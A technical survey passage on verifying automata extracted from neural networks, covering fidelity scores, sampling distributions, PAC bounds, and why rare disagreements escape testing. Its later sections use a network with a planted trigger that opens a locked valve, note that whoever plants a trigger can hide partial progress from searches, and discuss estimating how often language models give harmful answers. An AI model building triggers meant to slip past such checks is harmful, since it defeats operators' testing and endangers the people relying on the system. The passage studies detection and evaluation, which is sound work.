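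In Track 2, the winning team turned the network's probabilities into a small set of outputs by sorting them on the validation words and dividing them into between 10 and 200 intervals. The team then used L* or KV to learn an automaton that predicts the interval for each word and returns that interval's average value. The automata had 55 to 1,412 states, and their errors were tiny. On two datasets of biological sequences, the top two teams both had an error that was zero to seven decimal places, even after the organisers had multiplied it by a million. These scores may be weak evidence that the automata were accurate, because a model that returned zero for every word would have achieved the same score if every test word had a probability below one in ten million, as is likely for long sequences of 20 different symbols.

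### An identity test for weighted automata

Nobody can add up the L1 distance word by word, but a sample may be enough to decide whether it is large or small. In October 2026, Agarwal and colleagues proposed such a test for weighted automata. The test uses the automaton's known distribution Q and words drawn from the network's distribution P. According to their theorem, it accepts if the distance is below ε and rejects if it is above ε, in each case with probability at least 1 − δ.

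1. Choose a length θ such that the automaton gives all longer words together a probability below ε/3.
2. Count the words of up to θ symbols. Call this number k.
3. Draw a sample from the network, with a size of order √k/ε² + (k/log k) · log(1/δ).
4. Reject if more than ε/3 of the sample is longer than θ.
5. Otherwise, apply an existing test for finite sets to the short words. That test reliably accepts if their part of the distance is below ε/3 and reliably rejects if it is above ε. In between, it may do either.

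The term √k/ε² accounts for the samples needed to tell an exact match from a large difference. The term k/log k accounts for the additional samples needed to tolerate small differences, and it is the larger of the two when k is large. The number of words k grows exponentially with θ. With two symbols, θ = 20 and ε = 0.1, both terms are about 145,000, which is manageable. With 28 symbols and the same length, k/log k is about 10²⁷. For a language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, it is about 6 × 10²¹ at a length of only five tokens.

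The theorem can't be right as stated, because no finite sample is enough to reliably distinguish a distance just below ε from one just above it. The published proof sketch has an error at the corresponding step. It assumes a total distance below ε, notes that the long words contribute less than 2ε/3, and concludes that the short words contribute less than ε/3. But the long words may contribute almost nothing, so it follows only that the short words contribute less than ε.

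For example, let ε = 0.1, and suppose the automaton produces only the words *a* and *b*, each with probability 0.5, while the network produces them with probabilities 0.54 and 0.46. The distance is 0.08, so the test should accept. But all of this distance comes from short words, and 0.08 lies between ε/3 and ε, where the finite test has no guaranteed result.

The argument for rejection has the same gap. Suppose the long words contribute 0.06 to the distance and the short words another 0.06. The total of 0.12 is above ε, so the test should reject. But 0.06 from the short words is again in the range where the finite test may accept.

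The test needs a gap between the distance at which it must accept and the distance at which it must reject. One way to repair it is to choose θ so that the automaton gives longer words a probability below ε/12, and have the finite test treat all longer words as a single extra outcome. The test then reliably accepts at distances below ε/3 and reliably rejects at distances above 5ε/3, and may do either in between.

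The published formula for θ also seems to contain a mistake. For example, an automaton with one state that stops after each symbol with probability 0.01 produces words of 99 symbols on average. For ε/3 = 0.01, the formula gives θ = 1, although 98% of the words are longer than that. The correct length is 458. Even with an alphabet of two symbols, k is then about 10¹³⁸, and no one could draw a sample of the required size.

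Agarwal and colleagues have not implemented the test, and they name the exponential growth as the main barrier. The test could be practical only for short words over small alphabets.

### Scores that test the states

The scores described so far compare outputs. An automaton also has a structure that the network should match. If two words lead to the same state, the network should accept the same continuations after each. L* uses this principle, known as the Myhill–Nerode theorem, to decide which words share a state.

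In the Tomita 1 example, the two-state DFA fails badly by this standard despite its agreement rate of 99.5%. It puts every word made only of 1s into a single state. There are 11 such words of up to ten symbols, including the empty word, and they form 55 pairs. The network accepts the same continuations after both words in only 6 of these pairs, because until it has read seven 1s, its response to a later 0 depends on how many it has read.

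Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, turned the theorem into two scores for testing whether a network trained on sequences from a known DFA, such as the moves of a game, has learned that DFA. The usual test is whether the network's next symbol is valid. They use a simple game to show why this is too easy. Two players drop disks into seven columns that hold n disks each, and a move is valid if the column isn't full. A model that chooses a column at random always makes a valid move when no column is full, which is the case in more than 99% of positions for n = 1,000.

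A tester may therefore need a long continuation to tell two positions apart. Their scores use the boundary between two states, which is the set of continuations that are valid from one state but not from the other, and whose shorter prefixes are all valid from both. The tester picks a word leading to each state and compares the true boundary with the network's. Boundary recall is the share of the true boundary that the network reproduces, and boundary precision is the share of the network's boundary that is correct. The network counts as accepting a continuation if it gives each symbol in it a probability above a threshold such as 0.01.

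The distinction score applies these measures to words that lead to different states. The compression score uses words that lead to the same state, where the true boundary is empty and only precision is defined. In their main experiment, Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in Manhattan, using three kinds of route. They then tested how well the networks performed when random detours replaced 10% of their turns.

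| Training routes | Valid next turns | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall | Valid routes with detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| Shortest paths with noise | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 | 0.03 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

All three networks look perfect when judged on next turns, and 96% to 99% of their routes were valid without detours. The new scores separate the network that can cope with detours from the two that can't. Three networks are little evidence, but Vafa and colleagues found the same pattern with the board game Othello. A network trained on artificial games did well on both scores and kept playing valid moves after forced detours, while one trained on championship games did badly on the scores and failed immediately after detours.

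The compression score is very strict. The true boundary is empty, so a single continuation in the network's boundary reduces the precision for that pair of words to zero. A symbol with a probability of 0.011 after one word and 0.009 after the other is enough. A compression score of 0.10 therefore means that nine pairs in ten show at least one difference, which may be small.

This strictness may explain some of the results when the researchers tested eight language models available in early 2024 on logic puzzles. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues fixed the answer, but its compression score was 0.21. The highest compression score of any model was 0.53.

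In these experiments, the reference is a DFA that the researchers already knew. With an extracted automaton as the reference, the same formulas would measure fidelity. They would weight errors differently from an agreement rate, because Vafa and colleagues sample random states rather than random words. A state that only one word in a million reaches would count as much as the start state, as it does in a conformance test suite.

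Testers can try only a limited number of continuations. *The Myhill-Nerode Theorem for Bounded Interaction* (2026) adapts the theorem to this situation. It groups histories if no observer with limited memory can tell them apart within a limited number of steps. If the match within each group is exact, the reduced model gives every such observer exactly the same probabilities as the original system. An observer with more memory or more steps might still notice a difference.

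A good score for state structure can also come from the input rather than from anything the network has learned. In *Markovian Circuit Tracing*, Abdullah X (2026) trained 15 small transformers on sequences from a random process with four hidden states and six visible symbols. The symbols reveal the hidden state fairly well in the easy version of the process but very little in the hard version. All the transformers came close to the best possible predictions. He then grouped each network's internal values into four clusters, treated the clusters as states, and compared the transitions between them with those of the real process. The table shows the average error, measured as Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for a perfect match.

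| Version | Trained network | Untrained network | Shuffled states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.114 | 0.120 | 0.379 |
| Medium | 0.221 | 0.271 | 0.355 |
| Hard | 0.360 | 0.350 | 0.367 |

In the hard version, the networks predicted almost perfectly, but the clusters matched the real process no better than shuffled states did. In the easy version, the clusters matched well, but those from an untrained network matched almost as well, because its internal values already reflect the visible symbols. Training made a clear difference only in the medium version. Without the untrained network as a control, the easy result would have looked like the best evidence that training had produced the four states.

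## How the verdict depends on the sampling distribution

A random check bounds the disagreement rate under D, the distribution from which the tester drew the words. People then use the network on words from another distribution, D′, where the disagreement rate may be much higher. Researchers differ on how useful a bound under D is when D′ is unknown.

### Carrying a bound from D to D′

Let B be the set of words that the network and the automaton classify differently, and let D(B) and D′(B) be its probabilities under the distributions D and D′. Two inequalities bound D′(B) from above.

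The ratio bound applies if no word is more than r times as likely under D′ as under D. Each word in B then adds at most r times as much to D′(B) as to D(B), so

D′(B) ≤ r · D(B)

The distance bound uses the total variation distance TV, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that D and D′ give to any set of words. Since B is one such set,

D′(B) ≤ D(B) + TV(D, D′)

For example, the Tomita 1 network from the discussion of fidelity scores differs from the two-state DFA on the words that begin with seven 1s and contain a 0 later, so these words make up B. D is the distribution Muškardin (2024) used for his experiments in *Modelling and Analysis of Machine Learning Systems with Automata Learning*, which consists of random words of 4 to 20 symbols, with every length equally likely. Among words of at least seven symbols, one in 128 begins with seven 1s, and D(B) is 0.55%.

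If the words in actual use have 16 to 20 symbols but are otherwise just as random, each of these lengths has probability 1/5 instead of 1/17, so r = 3.4. If the words in use have 4 to 21 symbols, no finite r exists, because D never produces a word of 21 symbols and the denominator of D′(x)/D(x) is zero for those words.

| Words in use | True disagreement rate | Ratio bound | Distance bound |
|---|---|---|---|
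| 16 to 20 symbols | 0.78% | 1.9% | 71% |
| 4 to 21 symbols | 0.56% | none | 6.1% |

The 6.1% is not overcautious. If the network and the DFA had disagreed on every word of 21 symbols, the true disagreement rate would have been 6.08%, and a check with words of 4 to 20 symbols would have given the same result.

Combining the two ideas shows that, for any r, D′(B) is at most r · D(B) plus the total probability under D′ of the words that are more than r times as likely under D′ as under D. A tester can therefore account for a few badly covered words separately and use a small r for the rest.

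For long words r is usually very large, because differences in the symbols' probabilities multiply over the length of the word. If 1s make up 50% of the symbols under D and 60% under D′, a word of twenty 1s is 38 times as likely under D′, and a word of a hundred 1s is 83 million times as likely. The tester needs a sample r times as large to guarantee the same error rate under D′.

An earlier method for extracting grammars with nested brackets ran the network only on inputs with properly matched brackets. It recorded all other inputs, a large part of the input space, as rejected without testing them. When da Silva and Yovine applied this rule to a transformer trained on balanced brackets, they obtained exactly the grammar of balanced brackets. They also ran the transformer on the 78 mismatched inputs that came up during extraction, and it accepted 33.

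### What each sampler favours and hides

Suppose a network accepts exactly the words with balanced brackets, over an alphabet of 26 letters and two brackets. The hypothesis classifies words correctly when their brackets are nested at most two deep, but it rejects every word with deeper nesting. The table shows how it would do in a first check with ε = 0.001 and δ = 0.01, which samples 5,299 words.

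| How the tester draws words | Disagreement rate | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 5 symbols | 0 | 100% |
| 4 to 20 symbols, all 28 symbols equally likely | 1 in 169,000 | 97% |
| 100 symbols, all 28 symbols equally likely | 1 in 120 | practically 0 |
| 4 to 20 symbols, brackets only | 1 in 104 | practically 0 |
| Half of the words balanced, with depths 1 to 5 equally common | 3 in 10 | practically 0 |

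Changing nothing but the length turns an almost certain pass into a certain failure.

**Random lengths and symbols.** Muškardin's sampler chooses every length equally often, so it readily finds disagreements that depend on little more than a word's length or its last few symbols. It tends to miss those that need a particular combination of symbols, and it never produces a word of 21 symbols. Garat and colleagues describe a sampler that makes every word up to a maximum length equally likely. With an alphabet of 28 symbols, 96% of its words have the maximum length, so it hardly tests short ones. Khmelnitsky and colleagues generate words one symbol at a time, with a fixed probability of stopping after each. Every word therefore has a nonzero probability D(x), but if the average length is 12, only about one word in 3,000 reaches 100 symbols.

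For six of the networks in the TAYSIR competition, Garat and colleagues drew only words of 22 symbols. Testing a single length can miss large errors. For example, a network that accepts words of every length except 1 agrees on every word of length 22 with a wrong hypothesis that accepts only even lengths. With lengths from 4 to 20, they disagree on 47% of the words. On dataset 6, an automaton with two states passed the check at length 22, while Muškardin and colleagues extracted one with 18 states. Both were almost perfect on the competition's hidden test words, so the two automata must differ almost entirely on words that were rare in that test set.

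Weiss and colleagues tried up to 1,000 words of each length. This is wasteful for short words, since there are only 28 words of length 1, but it gives a separate bound for each length. If a tester draws 1,000 words at each length from 4 to 20 and finds no disagreement, then with 99% confidence the disagreement rate is below 0.75% at all 17 lengths. The bound therefore holds for any mixture of these lengths, but it does not cover changes in how often each symbol occurs.

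Once L* has found the intended language, the extracted automaton and the network disagree only where the network is wrong. Training removes most of these mistakes on words like those the network was trained on, so sampling from the training distribution is a poor way to find them.

**Altered positive examples.** A tester can take words from the intended language and change one symbol in each, which makes the test more likely to find disagreements near the language's boundary. *MLRegTest* (van der Poel, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) is a benchmark built from 1,800 regular languages. It includes test sets of random words and test sets of pairs, where the two words are one edit apart and only one belongs to the language. Networks generally did worse on the pairs, and the researchers warn that random test data can make it look as if a network has learned the language when it hasn't. They measured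 the networks' accuracy, which equals the fidelity of an automaton that matches the intended language.

Testing only single edits of valid strings still misses mistakes on strings further away. In the email experiment by Weiss and colleagues, the network accepted *25.net*, which is *2@5.net* with the @ deleted, but it also accepted *5x.nem*, which is two edits away from the nearest valid address.

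Positive examples drawn from an automaton can also be unrepresentative. Van der Poel and colleagues describe a language over 64 symbols whose words must contain *aa*. If a program generates 20-symbol words by choosing at random among the arrows that can still lead to acceptance, it rarely picks two *a*'s in a row until it has no other choice. As a result, *aa* appears only within the last three symbols in over 99% of the words, compared with about 10% if all 20-symbol words in the language were equally likely. A hypothesis that accepted only words with *aa* near the end could pass a check based on these examples.

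A language model can generate its own test words. Most of these are words to which the model assigns high probability, so they are better at revealing words that the automaton wrongly rejects. The model seldom generates words that the automaton wrongly accepts, such as *]]]}* in the experiment by Weiss and colleagues with three kinds of bracket, so the test tends to miss them.

**Recorded use.** Logs of real inputs over-represent what is common in practice and omit what has not happened yet. Mayr and colleagues trained a network on 4,856 normal logs from a file system and used it to flag abnormal ones. In a test on 33,600 recorded logs, half of them abnormal, it classified no abnormal log as normal. Thirteen of the 29 message types never occurred in the normal training logs, yet each run of Bounded-L* found logs containing these types that the network classified as normal, on average within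 seconds. The test set included no such cases, so an automaton that flagged every log containing any of the thirteen types would have agreed with the network on all of those logs in the test set. Among random logs of ten messages, 99.7% contain at least one of the thirteen types, whereas the recorded logs contain them only in combinations that real failures had produced.

A tester can also choose D to give the bound a particular meaning. *PAC Learning-Based Verification and Model Synthesis*, a 2015 paper on learning models of programs, uses a distribution chosen so that the guarantee describes what share of a program's paths, up to a bounded length, the learned model covers.

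### The dispute over unknown usage

The defence of PAC bounds is that they are distribution-free, meaning that their derivation assumes nothing about the shape of D. Mayr and colleagues treat D as unknown and arbitrary. A tester who cares about real use can therefore draw the words from real use, and the bound then applies to it directly. *Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors* (2026) likewise defines two programs as approximately equivalent if they differ on at most a share ε of the inputs in the population of interest.

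This defence is stronger for automaton extraction than for most of machine learning, where examples from the new distribution usually come without correct answers. *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (2025) studies that harder case, in which the learner has labelled examples from the training distribution but only unlabelled ones from the test distribution, and may abstain if the two differ too much. In extraction, a tester with a few thousand words from real use can run both the network and the automaton on them and get a new bound under D′. The inequalities above are needed only when no such words are available, for instance before anyone has used the network.

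*On Computability, Learnability and Extractability of Finite State Machines* (2020) argues that distribution-free generalisation bounds are impossible when the network's language need not be one that a DFA can define. The PAC check still bounds the error of a finished automaton under any D, but a learner isn't guaranteed to find a good automaton for every D. If a tester samples from the inputs the network receives in real use, the check is valid, but there may be no hypothesis that passes it.

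Muškardin argues against relying on the bounds because they can create "a false sense of security" if the sampling distribution doesn't match how people use the system. He recommends guided testing when the usage is unknown. His main evidence is the bracket network, where guided testing quickly found disagreements that a random check had missed.

That experiment shows that the disagreement rate is much higher under some distribution than under D, but not that any user's words follow such a distribution. Someone who switches to guided testing also loses the bound.

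Experiments by Garat and colleagues with artificial DFAs of 100 to 1,000 states also favour guided testing. Testing with purely random words found the correct automaton less often as the number of states grew, while starting random words from every known state of the hypothesis avoided this decline. Some of the difference may come from the amount of testing, because the purely random method always had 3,000 symbols in total, while the guided method had 50 per state, or 50,000 for the largest automata.

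The two sides agree on the mathematics, and Muškardin himself points out that the guarantee is relative to the sampling distribution D. They disagree about what to do without a sample of real use. In that case the critics have the better argument, because a distribution such as strings of 4 to 20 random symbols is chosen for convenience and resembles hardly anyone's usage. Testers can reduce the problem by checking the automaton under several distributions. If the disagreement rate is at most ε under each of them, it is at most ε under every mixture of them.

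### Usage that changes

Sampling words from real use works best if the usage stays the same. Suppose a tester checks an automaton on last month's inputs and finds a disagreement rate of at most 0.1%. If 2% of next month's inputs are of a new kind, the upper bound on the disagreement rate rises to 2.1%, and testing more old inputs cannot bring it below 2%. The tester has to repeat the check on new inputs or estimate how the distribution has changed.

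Estimating the ratio D′(x)/D(x) is difficult. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) studies the problem for methods that output a set of likely answers. If the ratio for every input is known to lie between two limits, an exact PAC guarantee is still possible, but the sets are larger. If a single best estimate is used instead, the true coverage may be too low by an unknown amount. In the paper's experiments, an estimate based on a correctly specified formula worked, but a more flexible one failed with inputs of only five dimensions, mainly because it inflated the largest ratio. The ratio is likely to be even harder to estimate for words of 20 symbols.

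Most of these methods assume that only the inputs change, while the correct answer for each input stays the same. *Anytime PAC-Bayes for Constrained Density-Ratio Networks under Covariate Shift* (2026) reports a single failure in its tests, in a case that violated this assumption. The assumption is a common difficulty in other settings, but in extraction a network with fixed weights always satisfies it, because it gives a word the same verdict every time. Retraining the network breaks the assumption, so the old bound does not apply to the new network.

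Another option is to abstain on unfamiliar inputs. *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) shows how to turn a learner that can only accept or refuse a whole distribution into one that abstains on individual inputs. For an automaton checked on words of 4 to 20 symbols, the simplest way to abstain is to draw no conclusions about longer words.

A shift in the distribution sometimes does no harm. *PAC Reasoning* (2025) describes a method that saves computation on mathematics problems and escalates those with a high uncertainty score. The researchers set its threshold on 300 problems from one collection, then tested it on sets with 10% to 30% of their problems from AIME, a competition. The guarantee doesn't cover this change, but the average error stayed below the target because the AIME problems tended to have higher uncertainty and the method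 escalated more of them. A DFA lacks this protection because it has no uncertainty score.

The defence fails completely when an opponent chooses the inputs, because a D′ that always produces one word from B has a disagreement rate of 100%. The bracket hypothesis in the table passes a check on 4 to 20 random symbols 97% of the time, but anyone who suspects that it can't count to three can type *((()))*. At most, ε limits how quickly an opponent can succeed by drawing words from D. With ε = 0.001, this takes at least 1,000 words on average, which a small network can process in seconds. If the network has a hidden trigger word, the opponent already knows it and doesn't need to search.

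The sampling distribution matters in *Bridging the Gap* (2024), which analyses Sancus, a security architecture for small processors, by learning an automaton of how the system behaves under attack. Its PAC theorem assumes that the test inputs follow D, but an attacker can choose any inputs. The theorem therefore covers how well the automaton matches the system on random attacks, which may be very different from the best attack.

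A network's outputs can also influence its later inputs, for example when it controls a machine. Suppose the disagreement rate is at most ε at every step while the network is in control. If the automaton were in control instead, the run would be the same until the first disagreement, which happens within T steps with probability at most Tε. With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, the probability of any event during the run therefore differs by at most 10 percentage points between the two controllers. But the tester must have measured ε on runs controlled by this network. Inputs recorded under an earlier controller come from another distribution, and the new network may steer the machine into situations that the earlier controller never reached.

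## Why rare disagreements pass undetected

Suppose a neural network controls a valve. It reads commands, written as the digits 0 to 9, and opens the valve whenever it accepts the sequence so far. L* has extracted an automaton with three states: closed, open and locked. Command 1 opens the valve, 0 closes it, 9 locks it shut permanently, and the other seven commands do nothing. The network behaves the same way unless the first eight commands are 4, 7, 1, 1, 0, 9, 3 and 8. After this trigger, it opens the valve despite the lock and keeps it open, whatever comes next. The network and the automaton therefore disagree on exactly the words that begin with the trigger.

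### Checks that see only the verdict

A random word of eight or more symbols has a 10⁻⁸ chance of beginning with the trigger. With ε = 0.001 and δ = 0.01, the sampling check in round 10 draws 11,537 words and has about a 99.99% chance of missing the trigger. A 95% chance of finding it takes about 300 million random words. Random draws repeat some words and leave out others, so running each of the 100 million eight-symbol words once takes fewer runs and is certain to find the trigger.

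| Check | Test words | Chance of finding the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample, round 10 | 11,537 | 0.01% |
| Larger random sample | 1 million | 1% |
| Very large random sample | 300 million | 95% |
| Every eight-symbol word | 100 million | 100% |
| W-method, k = 3 | up to 67,000 | 0% |
| W-method, k = 7 | up to 670 million | 100% |

The W-method builds each test by joining an access word, a middle word and an ending. The access words here are the empty word, 1 and 9, so a test that begins with 4 must use the empty word. The middle word then has to contain the whole trigger, which first happens at k = 7, with 111 million middle words. The network behaves like a DFA with 12 states because it has to keep track of how much of the trigger it has read. The hypothesis has nine fewer states, so the theorem's guarantee requires k = 9, with 11 billion middle words.

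Guided testing, which did well on brackets, is worse than random sampling here. Two of the three access words begin with a wrong symbol, so the randomised W-method with eight-symbol middle words hits the trigger only a third as often as random sampling does. The reduced suites that Kruger and colleagues proposed can miss it altogether. One of their rules keeps only the symbols that lead the hypothesis to a new state other than a dead end. Here those symbols are 0 and 1, so the middle words consist only of 0s and 1s except for their last two symbols, and the trigger never comes up, however large k is.

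Edward Moore described machines of this kind in 1956 and called them combination locks, because a wrong guess at a lock's combination rules out only that one combination. Vaandrager and Melse point out that Moore must therefore have known how fast complete test suites grow. In 1964 Frederick Hennie noted the same growth and called for practical tests for machines that may have many extra states. Vaandrager and Melse present their weaker assumption, that every state lies within k symbols of an access word, as the solution to Hennie's problem. The assumption helps when a system has many extra states close to known ones. The valve network has only nine extra states, but one of them is eight symbols from the nearest access word, so the assumption holds only if k is at least 8.

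A tester can find an eight-digit trigger by trying every candidate. At one millisecond per word, running all 100 million takes 28 hours. At the same speed, a twelve-digit trigger would take 32 years, and a trigger of only three tokens would take about 4,000 years for a language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens.

### What a clean sample rules out

Solving (1 − p)^N = 0.05 for p gives the highest disagreement rate that is still compatible, at 95% confidence, with a clean sample (N words without a disagreement):

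p = 1 − 0.05^(1/N) ≈ 3/N

By the rule of three, if a random sample of n words contains no disagreements, the disagreement rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, because −ln 0.05 is about 3. For a clean sample of 11,537 words, that bound is about 0.026%, or one in 3,800. The trigger's rate is 26,000 times lower, so the sample provides almost no evidence about it.

Even a low disagreement rate can produce many disagreements if the network runs often. With ε = 0.001, a network that runs a million times a day may disagree with its automaton 1,000 times a day without violating the bound. If the valve network receives a million random command sequences a day, the trigger comes up once every 100 days on average and has a 97% chance of coming up at least once in a year.

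Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, do a similar calculation for language models. A model that gives a harmful answer to one query in a million will produce one a day on average if it receives a million queries a day. (Their formula equates this average with the probability of at least one harmful answer, which is only 63%.)

The rule of three also gives the sample size needed to make even one disagreement unlikely. Suppose the network will run n times in use, and the tester wants the chance of any disagreement in those runs to be at most 1%. The disagreement rate then has to be below about 0.01/n. Showing this requires a sample of 300n words with no disagreements, which is 300 times as many runs as the network will have in use.

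### Weighting disagreements by harm

The bound ε gives every disagreement the same weight, however much harm it does. Suppose an ordinary disagreement costs €1 and opening a locked valve costs €10 million. If ordinary disagreements occur at a rate of 0.001 per run, they cost €0.001 per run on average. The trigger that opens the valve is 100,000 times rarer, but it costs €0.10 per run on average, a hundred times as much.

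A severity-weighted bound would limit the expected harm per run instead. If c(w) is the harm that a disagreement on the word w would cause, this is

H = sum of D(w) · c(w) over all words w on which the network and the automaton disagree

The simplest way to bound H is to find the maximum cost C of a single disagreement, since H is then at most C times the disagreement rate. If C is €10 million, keeping H below €0.001 requires a rate below 10⁻¹⁰. By the rule of three, establishing such a rate takes 30 billion sampled words with no disagreements.

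If the tester can state in advance how much harm a disagreement on each word would cause, it is better to draw words with probability proportional to D(w) · c(w). If N words drawn this way reveal no disagreement, the tester can conclude that H is below 3M/N, where M is the average harm if the automaton and the network disagreed on every word. In the example, 57% of random eight-digit words leave the valve locked, so M is about €5.7 million and the tester still needs 17 billion words. Knowing the harms in advance hardly helps here because a disagreement would be dangerous on so many of the words.

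### Searches that need partial progress

Engineers who study rare failures have two standard ways to improve on plain sampling. Importance sampling draws words from another distribution q, in which the failure is more common, and corrects for this by counting each failure as D(w)/q(w) instead of 1. Suppose q gives each correct command in the trigger a probability of 1/2 instead of 1/10. One word in 256 then begins with the trigger, and each hit counts as (1/5)⁸, or 2.56 × 10⁻⁶. The average is 10⁻⁸, the correct rate.

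But whoever chose this q already knew the trigger. The probabilities that q gives to the 100 million eight-symbol words add up to 1, so they average 10⁻⁸ whatever q is. If each word is equally likely to be the trigger, no q finds it faster on average than uniform sampling.

Multilevel splitting breaks one tiny probability into a product of larger ones. The tester draws 1,000 random words and keeps the 100 or so that begin with 4, the trigger's first symbol. The tester then copies these until there are 1,000 again and redraws everything after the first symbol. About 100 of the new words begin with 47, and the tester repeats the process with those. After eight rounds and 8,000 words, the tester has found the trigger and estimated its rate with a typical error of about 27%. But this works only if the tester can tell that a word beginning with 47 is closer to the trigger than one beginning with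 46.

Whether this is possible depends on what the tester can observe. Most networks compute a score and then round it to a verdict. If the tester can see the score and each correct command raises it a little, the tester can try all ten commands in each of the eight positions and find the trigger with 80 words. If the score changes only when all eight commands are correct, splitting and step-by-step search can't narrow the candidates, and the tester still has 100 million to search.

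A recurrent network has to record its progress through the trigger 47110938 in its hidden state. If that state were the same after 4711093 as after 9, the next 8 would have the same effect in both cases. But hidden states also differ for many harmless reasons, and a tester who doesn't know the trigger can't tell which differences matter. A transformer doesn't need to track progress in stages, because it can compare all eight commands at once.

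Many real disagreements are easier to find than this trigger, such as those Muškardin and colleagues found when they tested their 18-state TAYSIR automaton more intensively. In the bracket networks, each extra pair of brackets brought the search closer to the next mistake. Someone who plants a trigger can try to ensure that no such series of steps leads to it.

### Evidence from language models

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) tested importance sampling on transformers with one, two and four layers. Wu and Hilton drew inputs from eight simple distributions, such as random hexadecimal text, and estimated how often a given token would be the network's top prediction. The true probabilities lay between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, which they measured by running each network about 4.3 billion times per distribution. Each estimation method could use only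 65,536 runs, too few for plain sampling to estimate such small probabilities.

Both importance-sampling methods use gradients, which show how a small change to the input would affect the target token's score. The first method adjusts the probability of each input token separately, according to its average effect on the score. The second moves from one input to another by changing one token at a time, so it can also find combinations of tokens that affect the score, as when the score is high only if the last two tokens match. The first, simpler method did better on the smaller networks and the second on the larger ones, and both clearly beat plain sampling.

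A gradient is useful only if the score changes with partial progress. Even in these experiments, the search often found no suitable input and returned an estimate of zero. Wu and Hilton corrected such estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object that nobody knows the true probabilities in practice. An estimate of zero is the worst error for a safety check, because a network without a trigger would get the same estimate.

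Angell and colleagues used importance sampling for a different kind of rare event. They estimated how often a model's randomly drawn answers to a fixed query are harmful. To make such answers more common, they altered the model's internal values to push it towards compliance, then reweighted the results. This took 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain sampling, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around 10⁻⁴.

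Their results also show how misleading it can be to test each query only once. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when it always chose the likeliest next token. When the researchers drew 10,000 random answers per request, 74% of the requests led to at least one harmful answer. But the valve network always classifies a given word the same way, so testers have to find the right input, and repeating the same one doesn't help.

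### Estimating the rate without finding the trigger

We can sometimes estimate how often an event happens without seeing it happen. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a scrambled code of 256 bits. Finding an input that produces a particular code is infeasible, but we can easily estimate the probability of that code by treating the output as random.

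One method for estimating the probability of rare outputs uses a network's internal values. It records the values just before the output in n runs, splits each set into two uncorrelated parts, and combines every first part with every second part to make n² artificial cases. With 65,536 runs this makes 4.3 billion cases, enough to detect probabilities near 10⁻⁹. The method assumes that the two parts are independent, although being uncorrelated does not guarantee this. In one comparison, it did worse than importance sampling.

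How well such a method would work on the valve network depends on what the tester measures. Suppose one unit inside the network counts how many of the first eight commands match the trigger, and affects the output only if the count is above 7.5. The tester can find the exact probability of this in a random word, 10⁻⁸, by multiplying the match rates for the eight positions. Fitting a normal distribution to the count, which has a mean of 0.8 and a variance of 0.72 in random words, instead gives about 10⁻¹⁵, seven million times too low.

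Unless the sample happens to contain the trigger, the values in the layers after this unit are the same as in a network without a trigger. Wu and Hilton's method uses only these values, so it probably has nothing to extrapolate from and would give the same estimate whether or not the network has a trigger.

Parulekar and Liu's method has the same limitation. They apply multilevel splitting to the values just before the output, so they don't have to search through text. At each level, they keep the values that bring the target token closest to being the top prediction, copy them and move the copies at random. On Wu and Hilton's benchmark, the method avoided most estimates of zero. Wu and Hilton's n² method also avoided them but tended to overestimate, especially for the rarest tokens.

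Which method is better depends on how much each kind of error matters. When Parulekar and Liu penalised overestimates and underestimates about equally, their own method came first on two of the three networks and tied on the third. When they penalised underestimates much more heavily, the n² method did better because its errors were overestimates. They also warn that their method can reach internal values that no actual input produces, and they describe it as a diagnostic tool, not a way to certify safety.

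In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) calculate from the weights, without sampling, how the distribution of values changes from layer to layer. On networks with random weights, their relative error stayed below 30% for events 100 times rarer than sampling could detect with comparable compute. The method could in principle account for severity, because it estimates an average loss, to which a rare event with a very high loss contributes in full. But it works well only for untrained networks. Wu and colleagues expect that handling trained networks, or networks chosen to defeat the method, will require information about how the weights were produced. A network with a planted trigger is in the second group.

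Another approach extrapolates from the worst cases seen so far. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measure the probability p that each test query leads to a bad answer and track how the highest values grow with the number of queries. In their model, every tenfold increase in queries multiplies −ln p for the worst query by the same factor. If the worst of 100 queries has p = 0.0001 and the worst of 1,000 has p = 0.001, that factor is 0.75, and the forecast for the worst of 100,000 is about 2%.

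Jones and colleagues used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst of up to 90,000. Their forecasts were within a factor of ten in 72% of cases and underestimated the risk in 34%. The method assumes that the worst query lies on the same curve as the next worst. A tester could apply it to the valve network's scores, but if the score jumps only when the trigger is complete, the scores of other words don't reveal it, and the forecast is the same as for a harmless network. They also tested the method only up to a thousandfold increase in queries, and going from 11,537 words to 100 million is nearly 9,000-fold.

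### Fuzzing

Fuzzers look for crashes in a program by randomly changing its inputs. The most effective ones also record which parts of the program's code each input reaches. If a changed input reaches new code, the fuzzer keeps it and changes it further. Suppose an ordinary program controls the valve and compares the commands with the trigger one at a time. Each correct command then reaches a new line of code, so a fuzzer can find the trigger piece by piece.

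In *Complementing Model Learning with Mutation-Based Fuzzing*, Smetsers, Moerman and colleagues (2016) ran a fuzzer alongside automata learning on programs from a software-testing competition. The learner used a randomised conformance test for its equivalence checks. On nine programs with hidden error states, the learner found 252 errors and the fuzzer found 271, including 21 that the learner had missed. The fuzzer missed two of the errors the learner found. The fuzzer had about ten days, and the learner had just over seven.

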